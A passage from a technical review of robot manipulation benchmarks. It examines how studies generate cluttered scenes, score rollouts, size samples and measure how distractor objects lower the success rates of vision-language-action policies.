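Rasouli and colleagues also discarded scenes in which distractors hid more than half of the target from the robot's usual viewpoint, and scenes in which the gripper had no way to grasp it. They wanted the robot to be able to reach the target without first rearranging the table.

The 50% limit is the same whichever half of the target is visible. Half a banana is still easy to recognise, but half a can may not show the brand name. The limit applies to the starting view, and the arm may hide more of the target as it approaches. The rule also excludes scenes that a person could easily solve by leaning to one side or moving a box, and a robot with a wrist camera might manage some of them too. The covering tasks in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense deliberately include targets under other objects, so failure rates from that benchmark reflect situations that *Distracted Robot*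 leaves out.

The clearance rule has a similar limitation. It keeps other objects out of the space where the fingers close around the target, but not out of the arm's whole path, so a tall bottle well outside the clearance can still block the approach.

### Letting a program attempt the task

A more direct check is to have a program with full knowledge of the scene attempt the task. Allada, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Auditing Manipulation Benchmarks Before Training*, did this on a small scale after finding an error in LIBERO's stored scenes. The task files for the LIBERO-Object suite define a 5 × 5 cm square in which each target should start. In the stored scenes, the starting positions spread over 1.9 cm at most, and in six of the ten tasks the target always starts at the same point. These scenes had met every physical requirement, so only a comparison with the task files revealed the error.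 The team drew new positions from the full squares, with at least 7.42 cm between centres. For one task, they gave a scripted controller the target's true position, and it succeeded in all 30 new scenes they tried.

Guru and colleagues applied this kind of check, called a feasibility filter, to every scene in their benchmark. Their planner works in steps:

1. It picks one grasp from a stored set of grasps for the target.
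2. It works out the gripper positions needed before and during the grasp, and for placing the object if the task requires it.
3. It uses inverse kinematics, the calculation of joint angles that bring the gripper to a given position, to move the arm through them.
4. If the planner completes the task, the scene becomes a candidate for the benchmark. Otherwise the generator discards it.

For a target in a closed drawer, the planner first pulls the handle and then picks up the object. In packing tasks, where every object has to go into a box, it removes the clutter in reverse order of placement, taking the top of a pile first. The final 500 to 1,000 scenes per task come from the candidates that the planner solved. Its reported success rate of 100% follows from this selection and does not measure its skill.

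The planner does not avoid collisions and may knock objects over on its way to the target, so a scene can pass even if the only way to the mug is through a row of glasses. A policy can also succeed at picking this way, because the benchmark requires only that the gripper touch the target and lift it. In a home, knocking over the glasses would hardly count as a success. A policy that tried to go around them might fail in a scene that the planner had passed.

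The filter can also reject solvable scenes. The planner tries only one grasp, so a scene is rejected if a box blocks that grasp, even though another might work. The planner also doesn't move obstacles out of the way before picking up a single target, so the filter probably rejects some scenes that require this, which are among the hardest and most realistic.

Finally, the planner is given the target's position, while a policy has to find the target in camera images. Guru and colleagues also tested TiPToP, a planning system that works from camera and depth images, on the task with clutter around the target. It succeeded nearly twice as often as the best policy, whose success rate was 18%. An existing system can therefore solve roughly a third of those scenes from images. For most of the others, the main evidence that the task is possible comes from the planner that was given the target's position.

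## From rollouts to a failure rate: scoring, sample size and coverage

A generated scene fixes only where the objects start. To get a failure rate from a set of scenes, an experimenter has to run the policy in each one, decide which rollouts succeeded, and work out how far the result applies to untested scenes.

### Success conditions

A simulator stores the position of every object, so a program can check whether the robot completed the task. Wang and colleagues use a different success condition for each VLATest task.

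| Task | Condition for success |
|---|---|
| Pick up A | The robot grasps A and lifts it at least 0.02 m for five consecutive frames |
| Move A near B | The robot moves A to within 0.05 m of B |
| Put A on B | A rests stably on top of B |
| Put A into B | A is completely inside B |

The five-frame rule excludes a can that the gripper flicks upwards and drops. As in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense, knocking over other objects does not count against the robot.

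Rasouli and colleagues also report a "hard" success rate, which counts only rollouts in which the robot touches no distractor. In their cluttered scenes, π0 had an ordinary success rate of 47.0% and a hard rate of 9.3%. SpatialVLA, a model designed for better spatial understanding, scored 24.0% and 8.4%. π0's lead falls from 23 points to about one when touching a distractor counts as failure. The hard rate treats a light brush against a can the same as knocking it to the floor, which is too strict unless the distractors are fragile, such as wine glasses.

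Policies often complete the task despite touching a distractor. π0 touched one in 84.0% of the scenes. The published rates imply that it succeeded in about 45% of those scenes, compared with 58% of the scenes without contact. Some of that difference may be because the scenes without contact were easier.

A condition can also cover how the robot holds the object. For the instruction "pick up the hot pan", Guru and colleagues require a grasp on the handle. For each object, they labelled a stored set of possible grasps as good or bad. When the robot lifts the pan, the program finds the five stored grasps nearest to the gripper, and at least three must be good. This requirement nearly halved the success rates.

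### Finding where a rollout went wrong

Two policies with the same success rate can fail at different moments. Wang and colleagues record how far each rollout gets, and calculate a transfer rate from each stage to the next. If sₙ is the share of rollouts that complete stage n, and s₀ = 100%, then

Trₙ = sₙ / sₙ₋₁.

RT-1-400k, an older Google model, grasped the target in 48.4% of the "pick up" scenes, lifted it in 41.0% and kept it up in 34.4%. Its transfer rates were 85% from grasping to lifting and 84% from lifting to keeping it up, so most of its failures came before it had grasped the object. In the "put A on B" scenes, OpenVLA grasped A in 36.8%, moved it to B in 5.4% and succeeded in 2.1%. Its transfer rates were 15% from grasping to moving and 39% from moving to success, so its weakest step was carrying the object to its destination.

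Stage scores show when a rollout failed but not why. A policy that finds the can but closes its fingers slightly too high gets the same grasp score as one that picks up a different can, yet Wang and colleagues interpret a low grasp score as a sign that the model can't find the right object.

Emukpere and colleagues separate these cases with two extra measures. "Grasp-anything" counts a rollout if the robot grasps any object, correct or not, at any point. "Reach" counts a rollout if the gripper ends within 5 cm of the instructed object. Success requires the robot to be holding that object at the end.

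In one of their tests of the small model SmolVLA, each object started somewhere in its own 8 × 12 cm region. The gripper ended near the target in 93 of 100 rollouts, grasped something in 48 and succeeded in 37, so in most failures it reached roughly the right place but grasped nothing. In the 11 rollouts with a grasp but no success, the robot either took the wrong object or dropped the right one, and the scores do not distinguish these. A high reach score is also weak evidence that the policy has recognised the target, because a policy that relies on the target's usual position will also end up near it if the target never starts far from there.

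A more specific approach checks whether the robot completed a different task by mistake. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026) do this in MESA, a set of simulated tests introduced in *An Evaluation Framework for Compositional, Semantic, and Spatial Generalization in Robotics*. Suppose the instruction is "put the orange in the basket" and the scene also contains an apple and a bowl. After a failed rollout, the program checks for four other outcomes: the apple in the basket, the apple in the bowl, the orange in the bowl, and the bowl in the basket. It logs a distractor task as completed if it finds any of them.

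An apple in the basket is strong evidence that the robot could carry out the movement but chose the wrong object. The log doesn't record incomplete mistakes, such as when the robot picks up the apple and drops it on the way. It also doesn't record when the robot puts both the apple and the orange in the basket, because the program checks for distractor tasks only after failures.

Studies define a wrong-object failure differently. For Guru and colleagues, touching another object can be enough, while in the MESA log, the task must be finished. The two wrong-object rates would differ even for the same policy on the same rollouts.

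Measures of movement also add detail about successful rollouts. In *Is Success All You Need?* (2026), π0.5 succeeded in 98.8% of unchanged rollouts on one LIBERO suite and 97.1% with new background textures, but a typical rollout took 10.3% longer with the new textures. When the objects changed, success was 97.9% and rollouts took 2.4% longer.

### Metamorphic testing

All these scores depend on a program that recognises success, and someone has to write one for each kind of task. Metamorphic testing avoids this by comparing two runs. The test with added objects applies one of Valle and colleagues' five metamorphic relations, which are rules that predict how the gripper's path should respond to a change.

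| Change between the two runs | Expected effect on the gripper's path |
|---|---|
| A synonym in the instruction ("pick" becomes "grab") | At most δ apart |
| A new object away from the target | At most δ apart |
| Slightly different brightness | At most δ apart |
| A negated instruction ("don't pick the apple") | At least δ apart |
| A target moved by a distance ‖Δp‖ | Between α‖Δp‖ and β‖Δp‖ apart |

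The gap between two paths is measured by the Fréchet distance. If a person walks along one path and a dog along the other, and each can change speed but not turn back, this distance is the length of the shortest leash that lets both reach the end.

The rule about moving the target can expose a positional shortcut. A policy that still reaches for the target's old position follows almost the same path as before, so the distance between the two paths falls below α‖Δp‖. The negation rule is too easy to satisfy, because a robot told not to pick up the apple passes if it picks the apple up by a sufficiently different route.

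Valle and colleagues took 1,864 rollouts in which one of five VLA models had succeeded, and repeated each rollout once under each of five changes. They judged the resulting 9,320 pairs at three values of δ. Of the changed rollouts, 4,295 (46%) failed an ordinary check for task success. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| δ | Pairs that break a relation | Share of all pairs | Task failures among them |
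|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m | 7,182 | 77% | 51% |
| 0.2 m | 4,510 | 48% | 56% |
| 0.3 m | 2,300 | 25% | 62% |

The share of violations mostly reflects how the team chose δ. They set the three values near the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis, so about 80%, 50% and 20% of distances would exceed them even if the policies were much better or worse. The last column is more informative. At 0.1 m, a violation hardly predicts failure, because the 51% failure rate is close to the overall rate of 46%. At 0.3 m, it predicts failure somewhat better.

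An ordinary check misses violations that occur without task failure. Two experts reviewed a sample of 192 failures found by either the ordinary check or metamorphic testing. The failures that only metamorphic testing found included collisions, unsteady movement and needlessly long paths.

At the loosest setting, adding an object broke its relation more often than any other change did in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task. But Valle and colleagues placed the new object only 10 cm from the target, closer than VLATest's minimum of 15 cm. The robot might have to go around it, so some of these violations may be correct behaviour. Others may come only from randomness in some policies' outputs, and repeating each original scene unchanged would show how often that happens.

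### AI models as judges

On a physical robot, a program usually doesn't have exact object positions, so people have to watch the rollouts to score them. A vision-language model that could do this would save a great deal of work. Guru and colleagues tested such models on 611 simulated rollouts that they had sorted by hand into five outcomes. They gave each model a picture of the target and eight evenly spaced frames from the rollout.

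The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, chose the right outcome in 51.6% of cases on average. Always answering "no grasp attempt", the most common outcome, would have scored 29%. Gemini 3.1 scored 51.2%, but the two models made opposite mistakes.

| Outcome | Human labels | Gemini 3.1 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 92 | 193 | 21 |
| Wrong object | 157 | 257 | 191 |
| No grasp attempt | 177 | 114 | 161 |
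| Collision with clutter | 26 | 10 | 12 |
| Failed grasp of the target | 159 | 37 | 226 |

The policies succeeded in 15% of these rollouts. Scoring them with Gemini 3.1 would have given a success rate of 32%, and scoring them with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 would have given 3%. Even on the simpler question of success or failure, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 was right in 85.4% of cases, little better than the 84.9% it would have achieved by always answering "failure".

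The sparse frames may be part of the cause. A full rollout lasts about 20 seconds, with more than two seconds between frames. The simulator stops as soon as the robot has lifted the target, so a successful lift may appear in one frame or in none. The judges were models available in May 2026, so newer ones may do better, especially with more frames.

### How many scenes are enough

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 8 of 100 random scenes. Its success rate over all scenes that the generator could produce is probably not exactly 8%, and a confidence interval gives a plausible range. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which for k successes in n rollouts, with p̂ = k/n, runs between

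[ p̂ + z²/(2n) ± z√( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²) ) ] / (1 + z²/n).

For a 95% interval, z = 1.96. With k = 8 and n = 100, the numerator is 0.0992 ± 0.0565 and the denominator is 1.0384, so the interval runs from 4.1% to 15.0%. Wang and colleagues used 100 scenes for each number of distractors, so a model's score in one condition can easily be off by several percentage points.

With ten rollouts the interval is much wider. Eight successes out of ten give an interval from 49% to 94%, so the policy could still fail half the time. Yang and colleagues ran ten rollouts per task in RoboLab, so they report totals over all tasks. They recommend at least 100 rollouts for a claim about a single task.

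A policy with a perfect score may still fail in some scenes. If it fails in 1% of scenes, its chance of passing 300 random ones without a failure is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So 300 successes in a row barely exclude a failure rate of 1% at 95% confidence. Excluding a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000. After n rollouts without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

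Some researchers use a Bayesian interval instead. *Memory Without Curation* (2026) explains one version, which starts by treating every success rate as equally likely. After s successes in n rollouts, the success rate has a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. Guru and colleagues also report Bayesian intervals. None of their five policies retrieved an object from a closed drawer in 500 scenes, but the intervals still extend to a success rate of 0.73%.

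Distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% success rate takes about 356 independent rollouts of each, according to *Physical AI* (2026). That sample size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The survey also cites an audit of LIBERO results in which many reported improvements were not statistically significant.

Reporting the best of several versions biases the success rate upward, and the interval does not account for this. Emukpere and colleagues tried different training and control settings and reported the best result for each condition, measured on 100 rollouts. If eight settings all had a true success rate of 40%, the best would score about 47% on average. Testing the chosen setting on a new set of rollouts would remove this bias.

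An experimenter can save rollouts by stopping once the answer is clear, but checking an ordinary significance test after every rollout raises the risk of a false positive. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) presents a test that allows for repeated checking and needed up to 70% fewer rollouts than a test with a fixed number of rollouts. Partial credit for progress separated policies sooner than pass-or-fail scores did, since when two policies both fail, one may still complete more of the task than the other.

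### New scenes or repeats of the same scene

A policy with a 50% success rate might succeed half the time in every scene, or it might always succeed in half of the scenes and never in the rest. Retrying after a failure may well work in the first case but won't in the second. With only one rollout per scene, the two cases look the same.

Write pᵢ for the chance of success in scene i, p̄ for the average of these chances over all scenes, and σ² for their variance. If an experimenter runs n random scenes m times each, the variance of the measured success rate is

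σ²/n + (p̄(1 − p̄) − σ²)/(nm).

The first term comes from differences between scenes, and extra repeats do not reduce it. For the policy that always succeeds in half of the scenes, 1,000 rollouts spread over 1,000 scenes give a 95% margin of about ±3 points. Running 100 scenes ten times each gives about ±10 points, the same as running those 100 scenes once each.

Wang and colleagues ran each scene once per model. They justify this by saying they wanted to measure overall performance, and for that purpose a fixed number of runs is better used on new scenes than on repeats. But a single failure in their data is weak evidence that a particular arrangement reliably makes a model fail, because showing that the failure recurs would require repeated runs.

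Some scenes are harder than others, and the hard scenes are partly the same for different policies. Guru and colleagues ran π0.5, MolmoAct2 and DreamZero in the same 1,000 cluttered scenes, and all three succeeded in 38 of them. If their successes had been independent, the team calculates that this would have happened in about 5.5 scenes (multiplying the published success rates gives 4.4).

Results pooled across models are less certain than they look, because a hard scene can be hard for every model. Seven models tested in the same 100 scenes give 700 rollouts, but if many targets happen to be placed far from the arm, all seven scores can fall together. In VLATest, comparisons between different numbers of distractors are noisier because the target positions also change.

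The relevant sample size also depends on the claim. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) points out that for a claim about unfamiliar objects in general, the sample size is the number of objects, not the number of rollouts. VLATest's 1,000 "pick up" scenes with unfamiliar objects use 56 objects, so the sample size for that claim is closer to 56 than to 1,000.

### What full coverage leaves out

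Coverage measures how much of the range of possible scenes a test includes. Wang and colleagues adapted a measure called trajectory coverage from tests of self-driving cars. It counts the different positions of the target relative to the size of the table. For "pick up", coverage was 9% after 10 scenes, 64% after 100 and 100% after 1,000. They conclude that their scenes are sufficient but acknowledge that the measure is limited.

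Their figures almost exactly match what random placement would produce on a table divided into 100 equal squares. After n scenes, the expected share of squares that have held at least one target is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which gives 10%, 63% and 100%. This coverage depends on the number of scenes and the random sampler, not on how well the policy performs or whether the scenes contain distractors.

Coverage also ignores where the distractors are. With 100 squares, a target and one distractor have 9,900 possible pairs of positions, and 1,000 scenes can include at most about a tenth of them. A target and three distractors have around 94 million arrangements, before considering which objects they are or which way they face. A minimum placement distance rules out some of these, but 1,000 scenes would still cover only a tiny fraction of the rest. A test can therefore reach 100% coverage without placing a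 can in the one spot that makes a policy fail. Random sampling still gives a fair estimate of the average failure rate, but finding such spots usually takes a deliberate search.

Even the positions the test covers get few trials, since 1,000 scenes over 100 squares put the target in each square only about ten times. Five failures in ten trials give an interval of 24% to 76% for the failure rate, so an experimenter could not reliably tell from a square's score alone whether the policy is weak there.

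### Weighting layouts by how often they occur

A failure rate is always an average over some mix of layouts. Let f(x) be the policy's failure rate in layout x, and q(x) the share of rollouts in a real deployment that start from x. The deployment's failure rate is

F = Σₓ q(x) f(x).

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines performance in a similar way, as the average score over a distribution of real environments. A random test uses different weights. If it draws layout x with probability u(x), it estimates Σₓ u(x) f(x), and the deployment's rate differs from this by

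Σₓ (q(x) − u(x)) f(x).

Suppose a mug's usual place takes up 10% of a table, and a policy fails 2% of the time when the mug is there and 40% of the time when it is anywhere else. If a test places the mug uniformly at random across the table, the failure rate is 36.2%. In a kitchen where the mug is in its usual place 90% of the time, the rate is 5.8%. A test can also underestimate the failure rate, as when its generator leaves out crowded scenes.

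An experimenter who knows q can reweight the results of a uniform test by giving each rollout the weight q(x)/u(x). In the mug example, rollouts with the mug in its usual place get a weight of 9 and the others get 1/9. This corrects the average but loses precision. Only about 100 of 1,000 scenes have the mug in its usual place, and by a standard formula the weighted sample is about as precise as 123 equally weighted scenes. Drawing the scenes from q in the first place would be more efficient.

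Reweighting cannot recover those missing scenes, because u(x) is zero for them and there are no rollouts to reweight.

Finding q is the hard part. Guru and colleagues' survey of DROID gives a rough version for clutter: 13.6% of its recordings have no object close to the target, 27.5% have one, 22.2% two, 19.2% three, 8.1% four, and 9.3% five or more. An experimenter could weight the success rate for each number of nearby objects by these shares. The result would apply to tables like those in DROID, which may be tidier than those where people will use the robots.

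### When two things change at once

Most robustness tests change one thing at a time, but in a real kitchen the lighting and the position of a mug may both change at once. Fei and colleagues tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT, with 2,000 rollouts per condition, to find out whether the separate results predict the combined one.

Write s₀₀ for the success rate with neither change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ for the rates with one change, s₁₁ for the rate with both, and S for the sum of all four. Their "compositionality gap" is a covariance between the two changes among successful rollouts:

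Δ = s₁₁/S − [(s₁₀ + s₁₁)/S] · [(s₀₁ + s₁₁)/S].

Putting everything over S² gives a numerator of s₁₁S − (s₁₀ + s₁₁)(s₀₁ + s₁₁). When S is written out as s₀₀ + s₁₀ + s₀₁ + s₁₁, most terms cancel and leave

Δ = (s₀₀s₁₁ − s₁₀s₀₁)/S².

The gap is therefore negative exactly when s₀₀s₁₁ < s₁₀s₀₁, which is equivalent to s₁₁ < s₁₀s₀₁/s₀₀. The right-hand side of the second inequality is what the success rate under both changes would be if each change removed the same fraction of successes with or without the other.

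In Appendix F of LIBERO-Plus, OpenVLA-OFT succeeds 44.55% of the time when a changed layout is combined with image noise. The two changes separately give 71.75% and 71.50% in the same experiment. If the effects multiply, the rate with both should be 0.7175 × 0.7150 / 0.971, or 52.8%, where 97.1% is the success rate without changes in the paper's main results. The main results also give single-change rates of 77.1% for layout and 76.7% for noise, which predict 60.9% for both. Using that prediction about doubles the apparent shortfall, but it is not directly comparable with the 44.55% because the main results come from a separate experiment.

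The table compares success rates, in percent, for all pairs that include a layout change. In LIBERO-Plus, a layout change can mean added distractors or a moved target. The appendix does not list the success rate without any changes, but a value of 97.1% reproduces the published test statistics for the pairs with light and noise.

| Layout change plus | Second change alone | Predicted by multiplying | Predicted by adding the losses | Measured |
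|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 85.8 | 63.4 | 60.4 | 57.0 |
| Light | 82.1 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 57.2 |
| Camera | 57.3 | 42.3 | 32.0 | 36.0 |
| Robot's starting pose | 39.1 | 28.9 | 13.8 | 24.4 |
| Image noise | 71.5 | 52.8 | 46.2 | 44.6 |

Every measured rate is below the one predicted by multiplying single-change results, so that prediction would make this policy look more robust than it is. Fei and colleagues tested 15 pairs. For three of them, including layout with light, the gap between measured and predicted rates is not significant at the 5% level. After a strict correction for running 15 tests, five pairs remain significant, including layout with noise.

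Fei and colleagues conclude that generalisation cannot be broken down into separate factors, but this depends on how "no interaction" is defined. If the percentage points lost to each change add up, the predicted success rate for layout with noise is 46.2%, close to the measured 44.6%, and the prediction for layout with light is closer still. When the camera and the starting pose change together, the policy does better than addition predicts. Neither addition nor the rule Fei and colleagues use fits all five pairs, so experimenters who need the success rate for a particular combination have to test it.

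## What added objects do to a policy

Adding a few irrelevant objects to the table halves the success rate of some policies and barely affects others. Much of this disagreement comes from the experiments rather than the policies, because the experiments differ in how far the target moves between scenes, how close the distractors are to it, and whether the policy was trained on the test tasks.

### From zero to four distractors

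In VLATest, the first large test, Wang and colleagues ran seven now-dated models, released between December 2022 and June 2024. Three were versions of Google's RT-1 that differ in length of training. The others were RT-1-X, which has the same design but was trained on Open X-Embodiment, two sizes of Octo (a small model from UC Berkeley), and OpenVLA. Each model first attempted 1,000 random scenes per task, with zero to three distractors. The team then generated 100 scenes per task for each number of distractors from zero to four, which gives 700 rollouts per setting.

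| Task | Average success, 1,000 baseline scenes | Success, no distractors | Success, four distractors | Correct grasps, no distractors | Correct grasps, four distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up A | 12.8% | 17.3% | 8.3% | 199 of 700 | 107 of 700 |
| Move A near B | 6.0% | 8.3% | 1.1% or 2.3% | 196 | 152 |
| Put A on B | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.1% | 137 | 78 |
| Put A into B | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.4% | 152 | 65 |

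In the picking task, successes fell by about half, from 121 to 58. This drop is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the 700 rollouts are not independent. Three of the models almost never succeed at picking, and if the other four always succeeded and failed together, the drop would still be about 2.7 standard errors.

Most of the loss in picking success happens before the robot grasps the target. Adding four distractors cut the number of correct grasps from 199 to 107, while the share of correct grasps that led to success fell only from 61% to 54%.

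In "Move A near B", the robots failed at a different stage. They usually still found the object they had to pick up, but then failed to bring it to the right place. Correct grasps fell by only about a fifth, while successes fell from 58 to either 8 or 16 (the paper gives the final success rate as 1.1% in one place and 2.3% in another). This task has a second object to find, and every distractor is another possible destination. Wang and colleagues say the main problem in all four tasks was failing to identify the object to grasp, which fits the picking results better than the moving results.

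In the two "put" tasks, the success rate was already close to zero, so it could not fall much. Distractors still reduced correct grasps in these tasks, by 43% and 57%.

In one pair of scenes, RT-1-X picked up a Pepsi can as instructed when it was the only object on the table. When a 7 Up can and a Red Bull can were added, it picked up the 7 Up can instead. The grasp counts do not separate wrong-object grasps from misses, so the frequency of wrong-object grasps cannot be determined from them.

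### Lookalike distractors

Wang and colleagues concluded that a distractor's similarity to the target object has little impact on success rates. They compared scenes with lookalikes (cans among cans, or cubes among cubes) with the other scenes, using a Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether the values in one group tend to rank above those in the other. The p-values for the four tasks ranged from 0.443 to 0.657.

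The test had little chance of detecting an effect. If it uses one success rate per group for each number of distractors from one to four, it compares four values with four. Suppose the success rates were 15%, 13%, 11% and 9% with dissimilar distractors, and 12%, 10%, 8% and 6% with lookalikes. Lookalikes would lower the success rate by three points at every number of distractors, removing up to a third of the successes, but the p-value would still be 0.2 because the test does not pair rates by number of distractors. With four values in each group, p falls below 0.05 only if every rate in one group is lower than every rate in the other.

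The groups differ in their targets as well as in similarity. Every target in the lookalike group is a can or a cube, and if these are easier to grip than the average object in the database, that could cancel out the harm from the lookalikes. In the "put" tasks, successes were so rare that distractors could hardly reduce them.

*Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (Song, Kodagoda and colleagues, 2026) tested π0 and an earlier GR00T model in SIMPLER, using the WidowX arm, a single fixed camera and distractors chosen in advance. It added up to 18 distractors and ran 200 rollouts for each number of distractors. Some were unrelated to the target, and others resembled it or belonged to a similar category, such as forks and spatulas around a spoon.

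π0 succeeded at "put spoon on towel" in 43.0% of rollouts with 18 similar objects on the table. In a companion experiment with no distractors, it succeeded in about 86%.

The companion experiment used other spoons as distractors. When π0 was told to put the "green spoon" on the towel, its success rate was 86.0% with no other spoons and 75.0% with four. When the instruction said "spoon with green handle" instead, the rate fell from 85.0% to 57.0%. Both instructions require the same movement, and their success rates differed by only 1 point without other spoons but by 18 points with four, so the extra failures probably came from trouble identifying the right spoon.

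Song and colleagues also ran software that finds the distractors in the camera image and paints over them with background. With 18 similar distractors on the table, this raised π0's success rate from 43.0% to 77.5%. The arm still had to move among the same forks and spatulas, so physical obstruction can explain only a small part of the original drop in success.

Clutter does not hurt in every task. On "put carrot on plate", success rose slightly with a moderate number of objects before it fell, and painting over the objects made results worse. Song and colleagues suggest that the policies were trained on many cluttered tables, so a nearly bare one would be less familiar. Their results cover two tasks and two policies, but they are much stronger evidence about similarity than the VLATest comparison.

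### Scoring clutter instead of counting objects

The number of distractors is a crude measure of clutter, since a matchbox and a cereal box each count as one. In *Distracted Robot*, Rasouli and colleagues measured clutter with dual-view feature congestion, a score that rises with the variety of colour, contrast and edges in the whole image. The score comes from research on human vision and is based on the idea that a new object is harder to notice where many colours are already present.

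Lighting, background and objects all affect this number, so it can capture combinations that a count misses. But the calculation does not account for which object is the target. Ten red cans vary less in colour than ten different groceries, so they may well score lower, even though a particular can is harder to find among them.

The team added distractors, drawn from 61 YCB objects, to six SIMPLER tasks: picking up a Coke can, moving one object near another, stacking cubes, and putting a spoon, a carrot or an aubergine in its place. The table gives percentages of scenes. Its third and fourth columns split the successes in cluttered scenes by whether a distractor partly hid the target.

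| Policy | Success, original scenes | Success, cluttered scenes | Succeeded, target in full view | Succeeded, target partly hidden | Touched a distractor | Failed to grasp the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Octo | 17.3 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 1.3 | 86.7 | 43.9 |
| OpenVLA | 53.3 | 26.2 | 17.0 | 9.2 | 59.0 | 28.2 |
| SpatialVLA | 58.7 | 24.0 | 16.9 | 7.2 | 68.4 | 44.4 |
| π0 | 71.1 | 47.0 | 34.6 | 12.4 | 84.0 | 28.7 |
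| CogACT | 74.3 | 48.0 | 34.8 | 13.2 | 87.2 | 39.5 |

Octo and OpenVLA ran only on the tasks for the robot they had trained on, so their results are not directly comparable with the others. SpatialVLA, π0 and CogACT (another VLA from 2024) ran on all six tasks. π0 and CogACT kept about two thirds of their original success, and SpatialVLA kept about two fifths.

In *Distracted Robot*, the two columns on hidden targets must give successes with and without occlusion as shares of all scenes, because for every policy they add up to the overall success rate, apart from rounding. (The paper prints OpenVLA's figure for hidden targets as 0.920, but only 0.092 gives the right sum.) The paper presents them as success rates for each condition and concludes that policies do much worse when the target is partly hidden. Calculating those rates would require knowing how many scenes had a partly hidden target.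 If half did, π0 succeeded in 25% of those scenes and 69% of the others, but if about 26% did, it did equally well in both.

A graph of success rate against the hidden share of the target gives better evidence. Every policy's success rate drops steeply over the first 20% of occlusion and then levels off, except that SpatialVLA's falls to zero at the highest level. It would be surprising if slight occlusion did this much harm only by hiding part of the target. An object that covers a tenth of a can from the robot's viewpoint also stands close to the can, roughly between it and the camera, where it may get in the gripper's way.

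SpatialVLA touched distractors less often than π0 or CogACT, but it also failed to grasp the target more often. Its lower contact rate may be partly a side effect of those failures, because a robot that reaches less far into the clutter has fewer chances to hit something.

Policies with similar success rates failed at different stages. CogACT usually got close to the target but failed to grasp it more often than π0 did. π0 grasped well, but in many failed rollouts its gripper never came within half a metre of the target, which suggests that it was heading for something else. If the grasp-failure rate counts every scene in which the robot never held the target, then π0 held the target and still failed in about 24% of scenes, compared with 12.5% for CogACT.

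The recorded mistakes include taking a screwdriver instead of a spoon, and a blue, box-shaped tin of Spam instead of a green 7 Up can. The objects in each pair do not look very similar. In other rollouts, the gripper passed over the right can without stopping, or repeatedly grasped and released a Pepsi can without lifting it.

### Why the decline stops at five

Success in *Distracted Robot* falls as the first few distractors appear, then stays roughly level from five to twelve. This could mean that a policy able to cope with five extra objects can cope with twelve, but it could also result from how the scenes were chosen. Rasouli and colleagues reject random layouts that fail their checks on occlusion and grasping. A larger share of layouts fails as objects are added, so the scenes with twelve objects are a more favourable selection than the scenes with two.

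The position of the added objects also matters. Once a few stand along the edge of the clear space around the target, any others have to go elsewhere on the table, so they raise the object count without adding much competition near the target.

Success rates do not level off in the same way when plotted against the clutter score. Those of π0 and CogACT fall at low scores, hold steady in the middle of the range and fall again at the top, while SpatialVLA's drops early and reaches its lowest point about halfway. The score depends on what the objects look like and where they are, so a scene with six large, varied objects can score higher than one with ten small ones. The levelling-off at five objects therefore applies only to object count under one set of placement rules, and assuming that a sixth object is harmless in a kitchen would be risky.

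### Crowding the target in furnished rooms

MolmoSpaces-CommonSense (Guru et al., October 2026) tested newer policies in harder scenes. The objects are placed close around the target instead of farther away, and every rollout has a different arrangement of room, camera and robot. DreamZero scored highest on picking up a target surrounded by clutter, at 18.0%, followed by MolmoAct2 at 17.2%, π0.5 at 14.1%, π0-FAST at 8.2% and π0 at 2.8%. Piling the objects on top of the target lowered these scores by at most about four points.

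Success fell almost steadily as the number of objects near the target rose, and every policy's success fell by more than half with five or more objects. The planning system TiPToP also did worse in denser clutter, so the problem is not limited to networks that turn images directly into movements.

This comparison uses different scenes rather than versions of one scene. The clutter comes from each room's own objects, so a target with five neighbours tends to be in a different sort of room from a target with none, and some of the decline could be due to the room rather than the neighbours. Adding objects one at a time to the same scene would show how much.

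The team labelled rollouts of DreamZero, MolmoAct2 and π0.5 by hand and compared scenes with at most one object near the target to scenes with more. A rise in wrong-object failures accounted for almost all of the drop in success in the more cluttered scenes. Clutter therefore lowers success mainly by causing the policies to choose the wrong object, but only 157 of the 519 failures across all labelled rollouts were of this kind. If all 157 had been successes, the success rate would have risen from 15% to 41%.

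The number of wrong-object failures might rise with clutter even if the policy aimed just as well, because a touch can count as a failure and accidental touches are more likely when objects are close together. The labellers had a separate category for collisions on the way to the target, which should have caught some of these cases. But to use it, they had to judge which object the robot was reaching for, which is often hard when objects are a few centimetres apart.

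The collision figures differ sharply from those in *Distracted Robot*, 4% of rollouts against 84% of scenes for π0, but the two papers count collisions differently. Guru and colleagues counted a collision only when it made the robot miss the right object, while Rasouli and colleagues counted every touch, including those in successful rollouts.

Policies may choose the wrong object partly because their input images have low resolution. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a vision-language model of the size that robots use on a benchmark of locating objects from a description. The model's score fell from 29.5 to 7.5 when its input was reduced from several detailed image patches to a single 224 × 224 pixel image, the size π0.5 receives in MolmoSpaces-CommonSense. Higher resolution alone is evidently not enough, though, since MolmoAct2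 receives 640 × 480 pixel images and does no better than DreamZero, which receives 180 × 320.

A small early mistake can also become permanent. In physical trials described in *EyeRobot 2.0* (2026), a policy with a wrist camera often reached for the largest or most distinct object in view, and once the arm had moved towards it, the camera could no longer see the target.

### Policies that added objects barely affect

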